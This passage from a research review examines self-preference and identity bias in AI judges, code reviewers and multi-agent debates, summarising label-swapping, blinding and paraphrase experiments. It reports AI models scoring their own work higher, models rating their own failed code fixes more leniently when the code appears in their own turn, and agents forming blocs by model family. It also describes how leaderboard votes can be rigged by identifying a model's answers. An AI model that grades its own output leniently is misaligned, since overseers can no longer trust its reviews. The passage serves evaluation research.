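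The most innocent explanation is that the judges' own work is better, and this accounts for much of the raw win rates and of Kimi's high scores for its own selections. It doesn't easily explain a rank bias, which is measured with the answer held fixed, unless the judge sees merits in its own answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this explanation with two human readers, who didn't know which model wrote each answer and agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. Adding the readers' verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the judges' preference for their own model family, but the readers disagreed often enough that they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

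A judge can also show every sign of self-preference because it has consistent taste. Suppose training has taught GPT that a good medical answer lists every plausible diagnosis, and has taught Claude that a good answer commits to the likeliest one. GPT writes long lists and Claude writes short, firm answers. When they judge, GPT ranks the lists higher and Claude ranks the firm answers higher. Both have a positive rank bias, and each would have exactly the same bias if it had no means of telling who wrote what. A mistaken belief works in the same way, because a judge that wrongly thinks a drug is safe will have said so in its answer and will approve of answers that agree. (Paraphrasing experiments test for shared beliefs more directly.)

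Rank bias measures only the tastes that a judge doesn't share with the panel. A taste that every model shares favors all of their work equally, which may be why Żatuchin found almost no extra preference for a judge's own product descriptions, even though all five models strongly preferred machine-written ones to human ones.

The story selections are the best evidence against taste as a general explanation. A model's choice of 20 elements reflects its taste in stories, yet the judges did not, on average, score their own choices higher. However, the models chose the elements most useful for writing a story, while the judges scored qualities such as originality, so the two tasks may have involved slightly different tastes.

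If taste is the cause, changing the judge can help, but hiding names won't. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed between a panel with a judge from one competitor's family and a panel that represented all four families equally.

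## Experiments that change only who the judge thinks wrote the work

If a judge favours its own answers only because they suit its taste, it should give a text the same mark no matter who it thinks wrote it. Researchers can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing only what they tell the judge about the author. The text's quality, style and familiarity stay the same, so any change in the mark has to come from the attribution.

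The results look contradictory. Ten judges all gave the same work higher marks when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled another model's. Eight judges who saw the authors' real names favoured themselves slightly less than they did without the names. In a study of code review, telling models "you wrote this" had little effect, but they became clearly more lenient when the same code appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation.

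### Labels that name no one

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges showed no self-preference on average when they scored unlabelled selections of story elements. Chae and colleagues then added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. On a seven-point scale, the two overall scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and the scores for each of the four qualities had to be within one point.

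The judge saw one selection at a time. The prompt called it either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and every selection appeared under both labels. The table gives the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points whoever had made the selection, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored work higher under that label, by between 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.65 for the smaller of two Qwen models.

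Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with the judges' earlier, unlabelled ones. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised their scores for "own" work but did not reliably change them for "other" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work, and Llama lowered its scores for both. These increases and decreases are less certain than the gap between the labels, because only the labelled prompt included a statement that someone had chosen the elements as the most useful for writing one story.

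That extra information may also give a judge that trusts its own earlier choices some reason to rate the elements highly, because it is told that it picked them as the most useful. The higher score would then be a reasonable response to the statement, even though the statement is false half the time.

Another problem is that the label "another language model" mentions a machine and "your own selection" doesn't. Judges often mark work down when they read that an AI produced it, so this difference could account for part of the gap. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 well but not Claude, which scored "other" selections about the same as unlabelled ones and raised its "own" by 0.275 points. Calling the work "someone else's selection" would have avoided the problem.

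The effect was weaker for research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. Scores for novelty and excitement rose by 0.244 and 0.206, but feasibility scores fell by 0.116, so the judges were not simply adding points to everything labeled their own. The label may have made proposals seem both more novel and less practical, since bold ideas are often harder to carry out.

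### Real names

In one test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the eight judges ranked the answers to 200 of the medical questions again, this time with the real name of the model that wrote each one. They still ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, but the difference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. This change of −0.094 places (95% interval −0.148 to −0.040) is about 8% of the original bias. The bias fell for seven of the eight judges, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 was significant by itself after correcting for testing eight judges.

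The names may still have affected the rankings. Answer Rank Bias compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the outside judges' ranking of the same answer. If the name "Gemini" made every judge, including Gemini, rank Gemini's answers half a place lower, both rankings would fall by the same amount and the measure would show no change.

Opus's result may come from a similar effect. Opus already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so it could hardly rank them any higher. If the other judges ranked Opus's answers higher once they saw the name, Opus's measured bias would fall even if it ranked its own answers just as before.

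A model's name can carry a reputation that several judges share. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts of about 200 words for the same ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title, first with no labels, then with true labels, and then with two sets of false labels. The table gives the share of each judge's votes that went to its own posts.

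| Judge | No labels | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% (as Gemini) |

A judge choosing at random would pick its own post 33% of the time. Gemini rarely chose its posts when they carried its own name, but chose them half the time when they carried Claude's name. Under true labels, Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time, but the other two judges also gave Claude's posts more than half their votes, so Claude may have been responding to its reputation, as they were, rather than showing self-preference.

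Saraf and colleagues also write that judges given one set of false labels favoured work they believed to be their own, but their examples don't support this. Gemini favoured posts it had written that were labelled "Claude", and Claude favoured posts it had written that were labelled "ChatGPT", so the labels credited a competitor in both cases. The study is also small and gives no margins of error. It used ten titles, so one title on which a judge always votes the same way accounts for ten percentage points.

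A larger test of newer models found much smaller effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four without AI help, and only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document from Claude". Each judge scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames. Gemini gave scores 0.046 points higher when the filename contained its own name rather than a competitor's, while GPT gave scores 0.037 points lower and Claude 0.099 points lower.

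The scores of individual documents shifted more than these averages. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename contained its own name rather than a competitor's, but it scored an extract from a popular book 0.56 lower and an article on chess 0.49 lower. Random variation can't explain such differences after 152 repeats. But four documents are too few to tell why the label raised one score and lowered another.

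The way the judge receives the file may also matter. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the average score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. When Claude opened an uploaded file instead, the name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. The set-ups also differed in other ways, including the tools available to Claude, so the upload may not be the cause. Still, a developer can't assume that a label that raises scores in one product will also raise them in another.

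Popov then had the three models write 90 texts, in case the results had been weak because humans wrote the documents. Gemini scored its own texts 0.157 points higher when they carried its name than when they carried a competitor's. GPT scored its own 0.018 points higher, and Claude showed no clear difference. With no name attached, Gemini favoured its own texts by 0.551 points, so the name affected its scores much less than the text did.

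### "Human" and "AI"

Other experiments label the work only as human or AI. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took answers to 150 health questions, written by professionals and by GPT-4o, and labelled each answer as human or AI work regardless of who had written it. All eight model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the same answer as more trustworthy when it was labelled human, and most of the differences were significant. The 40 people in a laboratory version did the same, with average ratings out of five of 3.80 for the human label and 3.67 for the AI label.

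In a follow-up on open-weight models, Sun and colleagues replaced the label with the meaningless word "TAG". The ratings were closer to those for "human" than to those for "AI", so the AI label seems to lower trust more than the human label raises it. Popov found a similar result for the model-written texts, which all three judges scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under the name of an AI model than under a person's name.

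The judges are AI systems, so these results count against the idea that models favour AI work whenever it is labelled as such. Yet all eight judges in the health study rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' when their scores were averaged across labels. A model can evidently prefer the way AI systems write and still mark down a text for being labelled as AI work.

Sun and colleagues also examined *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier parts of the text as it produces the next piece, in several open-weight models. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer, and the "human" label received more than the "AI" one. But the label "TAG" often received the most, so attention to a label doesn't mean that the model treats it as reliable.

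### Work in the judge's own turn

A judge can also learn that work is its own from where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to fix bugs in real software projects and then rate how correct the fixes were. The projects came with tests, so the researchers knew which fixes had worked.

They compared three ways of asking for the rating. In the fresh-context version, the user's message contained the fix. In the previous-turn version, the fix appeared as the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, a single assistant reply contained both the fix and the rating.

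A useful reviewer has to rate working fixes above failed ones. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. If someone picks one working fix and one failed fix at random, AUROC is the probability that the working one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(working fix rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

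A reviewer that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates working fixes above failing ones has an AUROC of 1. When a model rated its own code, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. In a fresh context, the model therefore misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing fixes, compared with 8 and 11 in the other two versions, counting ties as half an error.

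The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code for comparison, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer in both cases. The comparison with another model's code gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn versions. If the caption is right, that comparison changed the reviewer as well as the authorship, and Claude may just be better at judging GPT-5's code. The fall from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 doesn't have this problem because it compares one model with itself.

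When the code appeared in the assistant's turn, ratings rose more for failed fixes than for working ones, which presumably had high ratings already and less room to rise. This is more worrying than a uniform increase, which a developer could correct by raising the pass mark. The model could identify its failed fixes when it saw them in a fresh context, so the effect isn't just an inability to recognize its own errors.

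Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's code. Ratings rose most when the reviewer had written the code, and placing another model's code in the assistant's turn usually changed them little. The researchers conclude that the models must recognise their own answers in some way. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model is more certain of each next word when it reads its own text.

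Results for essays support the same point. The researchers took essays that the reviewing models hadn't written, presented them as the models' own turns and asked the models how harmful the essays were. On average, three of the ten models became more lenient and seven became harsher. The changes ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

A developer could easily miss the problem. They would naturally test a code reviewer on stored fixes with known results, which other models or people usually wrote. The reviewer may score 0.99 on these fixes even when they appear in its own turn, but could do noticeably worse in deployment, where it reviews code it has just written.

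Khullar and colleagues also tested whether stating who wrote the code changes a model's ratings. They presented the code in a fresh context and said that the model had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The models rated security risk, not correctness. The result refines the account in *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, whose abstract describes the bias as a difference between actions a model thinks it has just taken and the same actions "supposedly written by another model".

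Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers report this test for only one model and only for risk ratings, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would help a model check its code for errors.

A fresh context did reduce the bias. When a reader asked about the LessWrong post *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers pointed to ratings made without any cue about authorship, in which models were hardly more lenient to their own code than to other models' code. The reader also noticed that GPT-5's code seemed to get lower ratings than code by the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and wondered how well the judges' ratings measured quality. That is a fair concern when comparing models by their average ratings, but it matters less for the AUROC figures, which the researchers checked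 against the projects' tests.

Starting a new conversation for every review takes more computation, because the model has to read the code again instead of reusing calculations from the conversation in which it wrote the code. Some forms of self-preference would also remain, such as the leniency that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5 towards its own unlabelled programs.

### Why the results disagree

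Some of the findings disagree less than they seem to. Chae and colleagues report a clear bias from the label "your own selection", and Khullar and colleagues report that stating authorship changes little, yet the two effects are of similar size. The first is 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or 7% of the range, and the second is half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5%. The descriptions may differ because the first effect is compared with a near-zero result for unlabelled work, while the second is compared with the large shifts that Khullar and colleagues saw when code appeared in the model's own turn.

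The studies also differ in what the judge could know about itself. The table compares their prompts.

| Study | What the judge read about the author | What the judge read about itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | "Your own selection" or "another language model" | Whether it was the author | "Own" label scored 0.43 points higher out of 7 |
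| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | True model names | That it was an expert US physician | Self-preference fell by 0.094 places |
| Saraf and colleagues | True or false model names | No identity reported | "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them |
| Popov | A name in the filename | Nothing | Own name changed scores by −0.099 to +0.157 points out of 10 |
| Khullar and colleagues | A statement of authorship, or only the position of the code | Whether it was the author | Statement changed little, position changed more |

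None of the three studies that used real model names reports telling the judge which name was its own. In the medical study, the prompt cast the judge as a doctor. The list included two models from each developer, so a judge that knew only that it was a Claude model couldn't have told whether the answer labelled "Claude Opus 5" or "Claude Sonnet 5" was its own. This could be one reason the names didn't increase self-preference.

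It can't be the only reason, because Popov's labels gave just the family name, which recent models usually learn in training, and the effect of a judge's own name was still small and inconsistent. A better test would vary the names on the work and put the judge's name in the system prompt in only some runs. Lehr and colleagues showed that one line naming the model can reverse its preference between two names, but neither they nor any of the studies in the table combined such a line with labelled work.

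Reputation explains much of what Saraf and colleagues found, including Gemini's low ratings of posts labelled with its own name. Chae and colleagues left out model names to remove this effect, and their judges still favoured work labelled as their own, so reputation can't be the whole explanation. A name's reputation may also change from one generation of models to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the name "Claude" in 2025, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no consistent preference for it in Popov's tests.

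A bias can look larger or smaller depending on whether judges give scores or choose a winner. In the blog study, the same labels changed votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of its quality by no more than 12. This is expected when posts are close in quality. If one post deserves 8.1 and another 8.0, a label worth 0.2 points barely changes the scores but reverses the vote. The rankings in the medical study should therefore also have been sensitive to names, because five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, and a small bias could have changed their order. Self-preference hardly changed, but a reputation shared by all the judges could have changed the order without affecting self-preference.

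Labels also seem to matter more when quality is a matter of opinion. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) had six older models choose between two answers to a factual question or two pieces of creative writing. The researchers then swapped the texts' source labels, such as "human" and "LLM". This shifted an average of 9% of verdicts on factual answers and 22% on creative writing, and the effect was larger on creative writing for all six judges. The judges mentioned the source in at most 2% of their explanations, so someone reading them would be unlikely to notice the effect.

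*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used a task that is easier to check, rating the logic of comments with and without common fallacies. The labels attributed each comment to a person, an AI, a person with AI help, or an AI with human help. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings under every label. The 505 human participants, however, rated the fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of five when the label credited a person, with or without AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 under the other two labels.

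The distinction between subjective and checkable tasks has exceptions. Marioriyad and colleagues also labelled answers as dating from 1950 or 2025. For five of the six judges, swapping the dates affected judgments of factual answers more than judgments of creative ones. This makes sense because a recent explanation of a scientific question is more likely to be right, while a story doesn't go out of date in the same way. A label may matter most when a judge treats it as evidence about the quality it is assessing. The code results are a bigger exception. Few tasks are easier to check than whether a fix passes its tests, but models still became more lenient when the fix appeared in their own turn.

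Another possibility is that a label works only if the judge finds it believable. The story selections and the restyled proposals carried few traces of their authors' style, so little in them could contradict a false label, and true and false labels had about the same effect. Ordinary text offers more clues to who wrote it. Gemini scored texts it had written 0.157 points higher under its own name than under a competitor's, but scored Popov's only 0.046 points higher. *Structured but Fragile* found no average shift when a judge's own name appeared on another model's work, and Khullar and colleagues found little leniency towards another model's code even when it was placed in the reviewer's own turn.

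Believability could also explain why putting the work in the assistant's turn matters more than stating who wrote it. Anyone can write "you wrote this" in a prompt, and a model has no way to check it. The assistant's turn is better evidence because chat software normally puts only the model's own output there. But Chae and colleagues, Popov, and Khullar and colleagues don't report asking the judges who they thought had written the work. So when a label has no effect, the judge may have ignored the author's identity or may not have believed the label.

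## Trials of hiding authorship from judges and debating agents

The simplest way to blind a judge is to leave the authors' names off the work. In the medical study, this did not reduce the judges' bias, and they favoured themselves slightly more without the names than with them. Using a fresh context also removes the judge's own earlier turn, and doing so made code reviewers less lenient. But neither method changes the text, and recent models can often tell from it which company's model wrote it. Some researchers have therefore also tried disguising the text.

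### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested a very light disguise of authorship. Their models read stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words, answered a multiple-choice question on each and gave a short reason. A judge then picked the better of two answers to the same question, one of them its own. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

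Before the judging, Llama 3.3 70B replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. It could not choose words from the question or very common words such as *the*. Human annotators compared 500 of the edited answers with the originals and found no difference in quality.

The five main judges became more accurate on pairs where their own answer was wrong, and so did four other judges, whose results are in the table. The last column covers all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right.

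| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong: before, after | Recognition of its own answers: before, after | Change in accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% | +2.3 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% | +0.1 |

The gains are modest. Kimi picked its own wrong answer in 71% of these pairs before the change and in 68% after it.

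Mahbub and Feng think that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63, and the synonyms reduced both. The judges in the table fit this account less well. Mistral improved the most, although it hardly ever identified its own answers even before the synonyms were added. GPT-OSS's recognition fell three times as much as Kimi's, but the two judges improved by about the same amount.

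The synonyms may have made the answers slightly worse, but that can't explain most of the effect. As a control, Mahbub and Feng had each judge compare answers by two other models, with and without the same kind of edit. The edits changed these verdicts much less than they changed verdicts on the judge's own work. The control doesn't establish that recognition is the cause, however, because a judge that favoured predictable text without recognising it could produce the same results. A model's own text is unusually predictable to it, and substituting a word probably reduces that predictability more for the model that wrote the text than for other models.

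Accuracy on all pairs matters more to a developer, and it rose for six of the nine judges. It fell for Mistral Small, Llama 4 Maverick (by 1.1 points) and DeepSeek-V3 (by 2.8 points), which was one of the most capable models in the study. This kind of edit is more likely to hurt strong models because their own answers are more often right. DeepSeek's answer was right in about 66% of its pairs, so an edit that makes it slightly less likely to pick its own answer in each pair will lose more correct verdicts than it gains.

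### Rewriting the rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers read like the judge's own writing. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, even though a small change of style helps a little.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a question asks why the captain in a story turned back. DeepSeek answers B, because the ship was low on fuel. Qwen answers C, because the captain feared a trap, and C is right. When DeepSeek judges the original pair, it has reason to prefer B both because the explanation is in its own style and because it agrees with B's conclusion. Replacing two words in B makes the style only slightly less familiar. If DeepSeek paraphrases Qwen's answer, both explanations are in DeepSeek's style, but they still give different reasons for turning back, and DeepSeek has read the same story and still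 thinks the reason was fuel. The conclusion also helps DeepSeek identify its own answer if someone asks which one it wrote.

Mahbub and Feng call this second influence shared belief. It explains why the preference survives the paraphrase, but not why it grows, because DeepSeek agreed with B before the paraphrase too. Perhaps Qwen's original wording had persuaded some judges, and the paraphrase was less persuasive. A model that thinks the captain was low on fuel may not argue well for a trap. Comparing how other judges rate the original and paraphrased answers would help test this.

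Mahbub and Feng then swapped the explanations to test whether style or belief had more influence on the judges. In the example, DeepSeek would see answer C with its own explanation and answer B with Qwen's. The three stronger judges moved towards the rival's right answer when it came with their own explanation, while the weaker judges became less accurate. Strong models may simply write better explanations, which would produce the same shift. The shift was smaller but still present when the researchers compared only the strong models with one another.

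They conclude that hiding authorship cannot completely remove self-preference, because a judge's verdict has to depend on what it believes. This seems right, since a judge that ignored its own reading of the story would have no basis for choosing between answers B and C. For such questions, adding a second judge that reads the story differently may be more useful than hiding authorship better.

Code is easier to disguise, because a program can change its style and still do the same thing. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they discarded the 2% whose output changed. The two Llama models then judged pairs in which their own program was wrong and a rival's was right. Each model faced six rivals. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve match-ups and stayed the same in the other four.

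The largest gain came when Llama 3.3 compared its programs with GPT-3.5's, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. Its ability to recognise its own programs did not fall in that match-up (13.6% before and 14.3% after), so something else must have helped. The rewrite may have made the faults easier to see. The samples also appear small, perhaps a few dozen programs in each match-up.

### Debates without "yours" and "theirs"

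In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote decides the group's answer. The usual prompt shows an agent its own earlier answer under one heading and the other agents' answers under another. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these headings and listed the answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

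In their main experiment each agent reads one peer's answer. The measure of identity bias uses only the cases where the two disagreed:

conformity = probability that the agent switches to its peer's answer

obstinacy = probability that the agent keeps its own answer

gap = conformity − obstinacy

identity bias coefficient = gap with the marks − gap without them

The coefficient is positive when the marks push agents towards their peers' answers and negative when they push agents towards their own.

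The measure includes a subtraction because an agent can have good reasons to switch answers. Choi and colleagues model an agent's confidence in each possible answer as a number. Each time the agent reads an answer, it adds a weight to that answer's number. It then chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. Suppose an agent has 3 units of confidence in its own answer and 2 in its peer's, and gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 2. Both answers end up with 4 units out of 8, so the gap is zero, even though the agent started out more confident in its own. With equal weights of 1.5, its own answer would have 4.5 units and its peer's 3.5, for a gap of 3.5/8 − 4.5/8 = −0.125. The identity bias is the difference between the two gaps, 0.125.

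The table gives the coefficients for groups of five agents, all running the same model, after one round of debate.

| Model | Graduate-level science | Medicine | Sentence completion | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
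| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The largest coefficient is for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine. With the marks, it switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without them, it switched 51% of the time and kept its own answer 49% of the time.

In 18 of the 20 cases the marks made agents favour the peer, whereas judges in the labelling experiments gave higher scores to work labelled "your own selection". The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Judges rate a piece of work, but debating agents are told to consider the opinions and give an "updated response", which they could easily take as a hint to change their answers.

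The coefficient can also overstate the bias. All five agents are copies of one model, so once the marks are gone, nothing distinguishes an agent's own answer from its peer's, and the remaining gap should be zero apart from chance. It was usually close to zero, but for Llama on medicine the gap went from +0.151 to −0.157. The coefficient includes this whole change as identity bias, so the reported bias is about twice Llama's original gap.

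Removing the marks hardly changed the groups' accuracy, although it changed how individual agents behaved. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B agents became 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and only 15% less likely to give up a wrong answer for a right one. This change should improve accuracy, but a majority vote can hide the improvement because the result is often the same whether or not one agent switches. Choi and colleagues also argue that hiding the marks should not be expected to improve accuracy in general, because it gives the agents no new information about which answer is right.

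Hiding the marks can also do harm. The researchers looked at five cases in which a Llama agent kept a correct answer when the marks were shown but abandoned it when they were hidden. In four, the agent gave all the opinions equal weight and settled on a wrong one. The researchers chose these cases because the agent had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

Knowing who is speaking might also help an agent because some members of the group know more than others. Choi and colleagues tried to test this on the medical questions by giving Qwen2.5 7B agents different characters, including a doctor and a general assistant. Removing the marks reduced how often agents followed the doctor from 52% to 35%, and the assistant from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third for both. But the doctor was not a real expert. It ran on the same model as the assistant, and both answered about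 80% of the questions correctly. What a group would lose by not being able to identify a real expert is still unknown.

### Groups of different models

The characters in that experiment all ran on the same model, so their answers didn't have the style differences found between different developers' models. Two studies from 2026 used groups of different models, and their results support different conclusions.

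*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system that rates political statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable standpoint. If their scores differ enough, each model sees the other two models' names, scores and reasons, and can revise its own. Dietrich measured how far the models moved towards their peers on average when the names were visible and when they were hidden.

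Hiding the names only at the revision stage changed almost nothing. Hiding them at every stage, including the name of the model that checks facts beforehand, slightly reduced conformity (by 0.030 to 0.087 points) in groups that used one model for all three roles, but increased it by 0.031 points in the mixed group. Dietrich concludes that hiding names at only some stages is misleading and that mixed groups are more robust.

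The data are too noisy to support either conclusion. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study also measured the version with visible names twice under the same settings, and the mixed group moved 0.354 points towards its peers the first time and 0.391 the second. This difference of 0.037 is larger than the effect of hiding every name.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families, including Qwen and Gemma, into two games that the group wins or loses together. In one, the agents must elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, and in the other, they vote to remove members one at a time. In every round, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others. In some runs, the agents could see every agent's model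 family, including their own.

When the families were visible, the groups split along family lines. Del Giudice and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 when the clusters of agreeing agents are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they match exactly. The score was 0.08 or less in every experiment without labels. With true labels, it was 0.24 to 0.53 in the election game and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. Success fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 55% more tokens to reach a decision.

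False labels had nearly the same effect. When the researchers told Qwen agents that they were Gemma, the agents sided with the others labelled Gemma. Colour names such as teal and coral also split the groups, so the agents didn't need loyalty to a real model or knowledge of its reputation. A label with no history was also enough in the case of the invented model Kingo.

The election game may exaggerate the problem. No candidate is better than any other, so a family label is one of the few things agents can organise around. Blocs are also especially harmful under a 75% rule. In a group of nine, a candidate needs seven votes, so two united families of three still can't elect anyone. However, when groups answered difficult science questions by submitting their elected leader's answer, labelled groups still answered correctly about 10% less often than unlabelled ones.

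Few real systems elect a leader, and the study used only open-weight models, so the effects may differ in size in other systems. But the remedy that Del Giudice and colleagues propose is easy to implement. The software that coordinates the agents can record which model did what, for routing and audits, without showing that record to the agents.

### Public voting sites

People can also be swayed by a model's name, so voting sites hide it. On Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors see the names of the two models only after voting, and votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, according to Contrary Research. The site also has a side-by-side mode in which visitors choose the models by name. Arena leaves those votes out of its public rankings but keeps them for research. Comparing them with the blind votes could give some idea of how much names matter to people,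 although visitors who choose their own match-ups may differ from those who don't.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that developers can test unreleased models on its site under anonymous labels. The policy has no rule for answers that reveal which model wrote them. Leaderboard operators often handle the obvious cases by discarding votes when the visitor asked for the model's name or the answer gave it.

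Discarding these votes doesn't stop a determined voter. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes two ways that someone who wants to promote a particular model could identify its answers. The easier way is to ask "Who are you?", which identified some models more than 90% of the time. The other is to train a detector on the model's answers, which works even if the model never gives its name. The researchers tested these attacks only in simulation, and Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts. The attack has probably become easier since then, because a voter could paste both answers into one of the newest models, which can often name a text's developer without special training.

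Hiding names should therefore still protect the rankings from ordinary voters' opinions of a brand, but it offers much less protection against someone with a reason to cheat.

### Judges from other families

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing a judge whose own output is not in the competition. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend reserving one model family for judging and never using it in the systems under test. Their main evidence comes from a 2024 search competition in which the judge was Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to assess whether a document is relevant to a query. They used Umbrela to reorder the results of the systems that had entered.

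Human assessors agreed that the reordering improved the results. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, it greatly exaggerated the improvement. It gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of paired comparisons, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Blinding couldn't have prevented this, because Umbrela was scoring choices that already followed its own standard.

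Dietz and colleagues also suggest a panel that decides by majority vote and leaves out any judge related to the system under assessment. They didn't test the panel, and under this rule different systems can face different judges. Suppose GPT, Claude and Gemini are both competitors and judges. Claude and Gemini would judge GPT's work, while GPT and Gemini would judge Claude's. If GPT is a harsher judge than Claude, Claude's work will get lower scores for a reason unrelated to its quality. An evaluator would have to adjust for each judge's strictness or use a panel with no competitors on it.

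Earlier results suggest that panels help but don't solve the problem. In the CV study, a three-model vote only partly reduced the judges' bias towards their own summaries. A panel that represents every competitor's family equally, like the one Awuni and colleagues used, cancels out favouritism only if all the judges are equally biased. The medical judges were not equally biased, so a balanced panel of models like these would still favour GPT-5.6 Sol, the most biased of them.

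A panel also can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as the preference of Żatuchin's models for machine-written product descriptions. A panel of those models would mostly have agreed, but their agreement wouldn't have been evidence that the machine-written descriptions were better. Dietz and colleagues make a similar point about judges from a reserved family, whose training data may overlap with that of the models they judge. Only people can provide a check on a preference that every available model has.

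### What models do when they know who they are dealing with

Naming models can be useful when agents work together. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the debate researchers, uses the term *interlocutor awareness* for a model's ability to identify the model it is dealing with and adapt to it. In one experiment, a model wrote guidance to help another model solve maths problems. The prompt either named the second model or called it "another agent".

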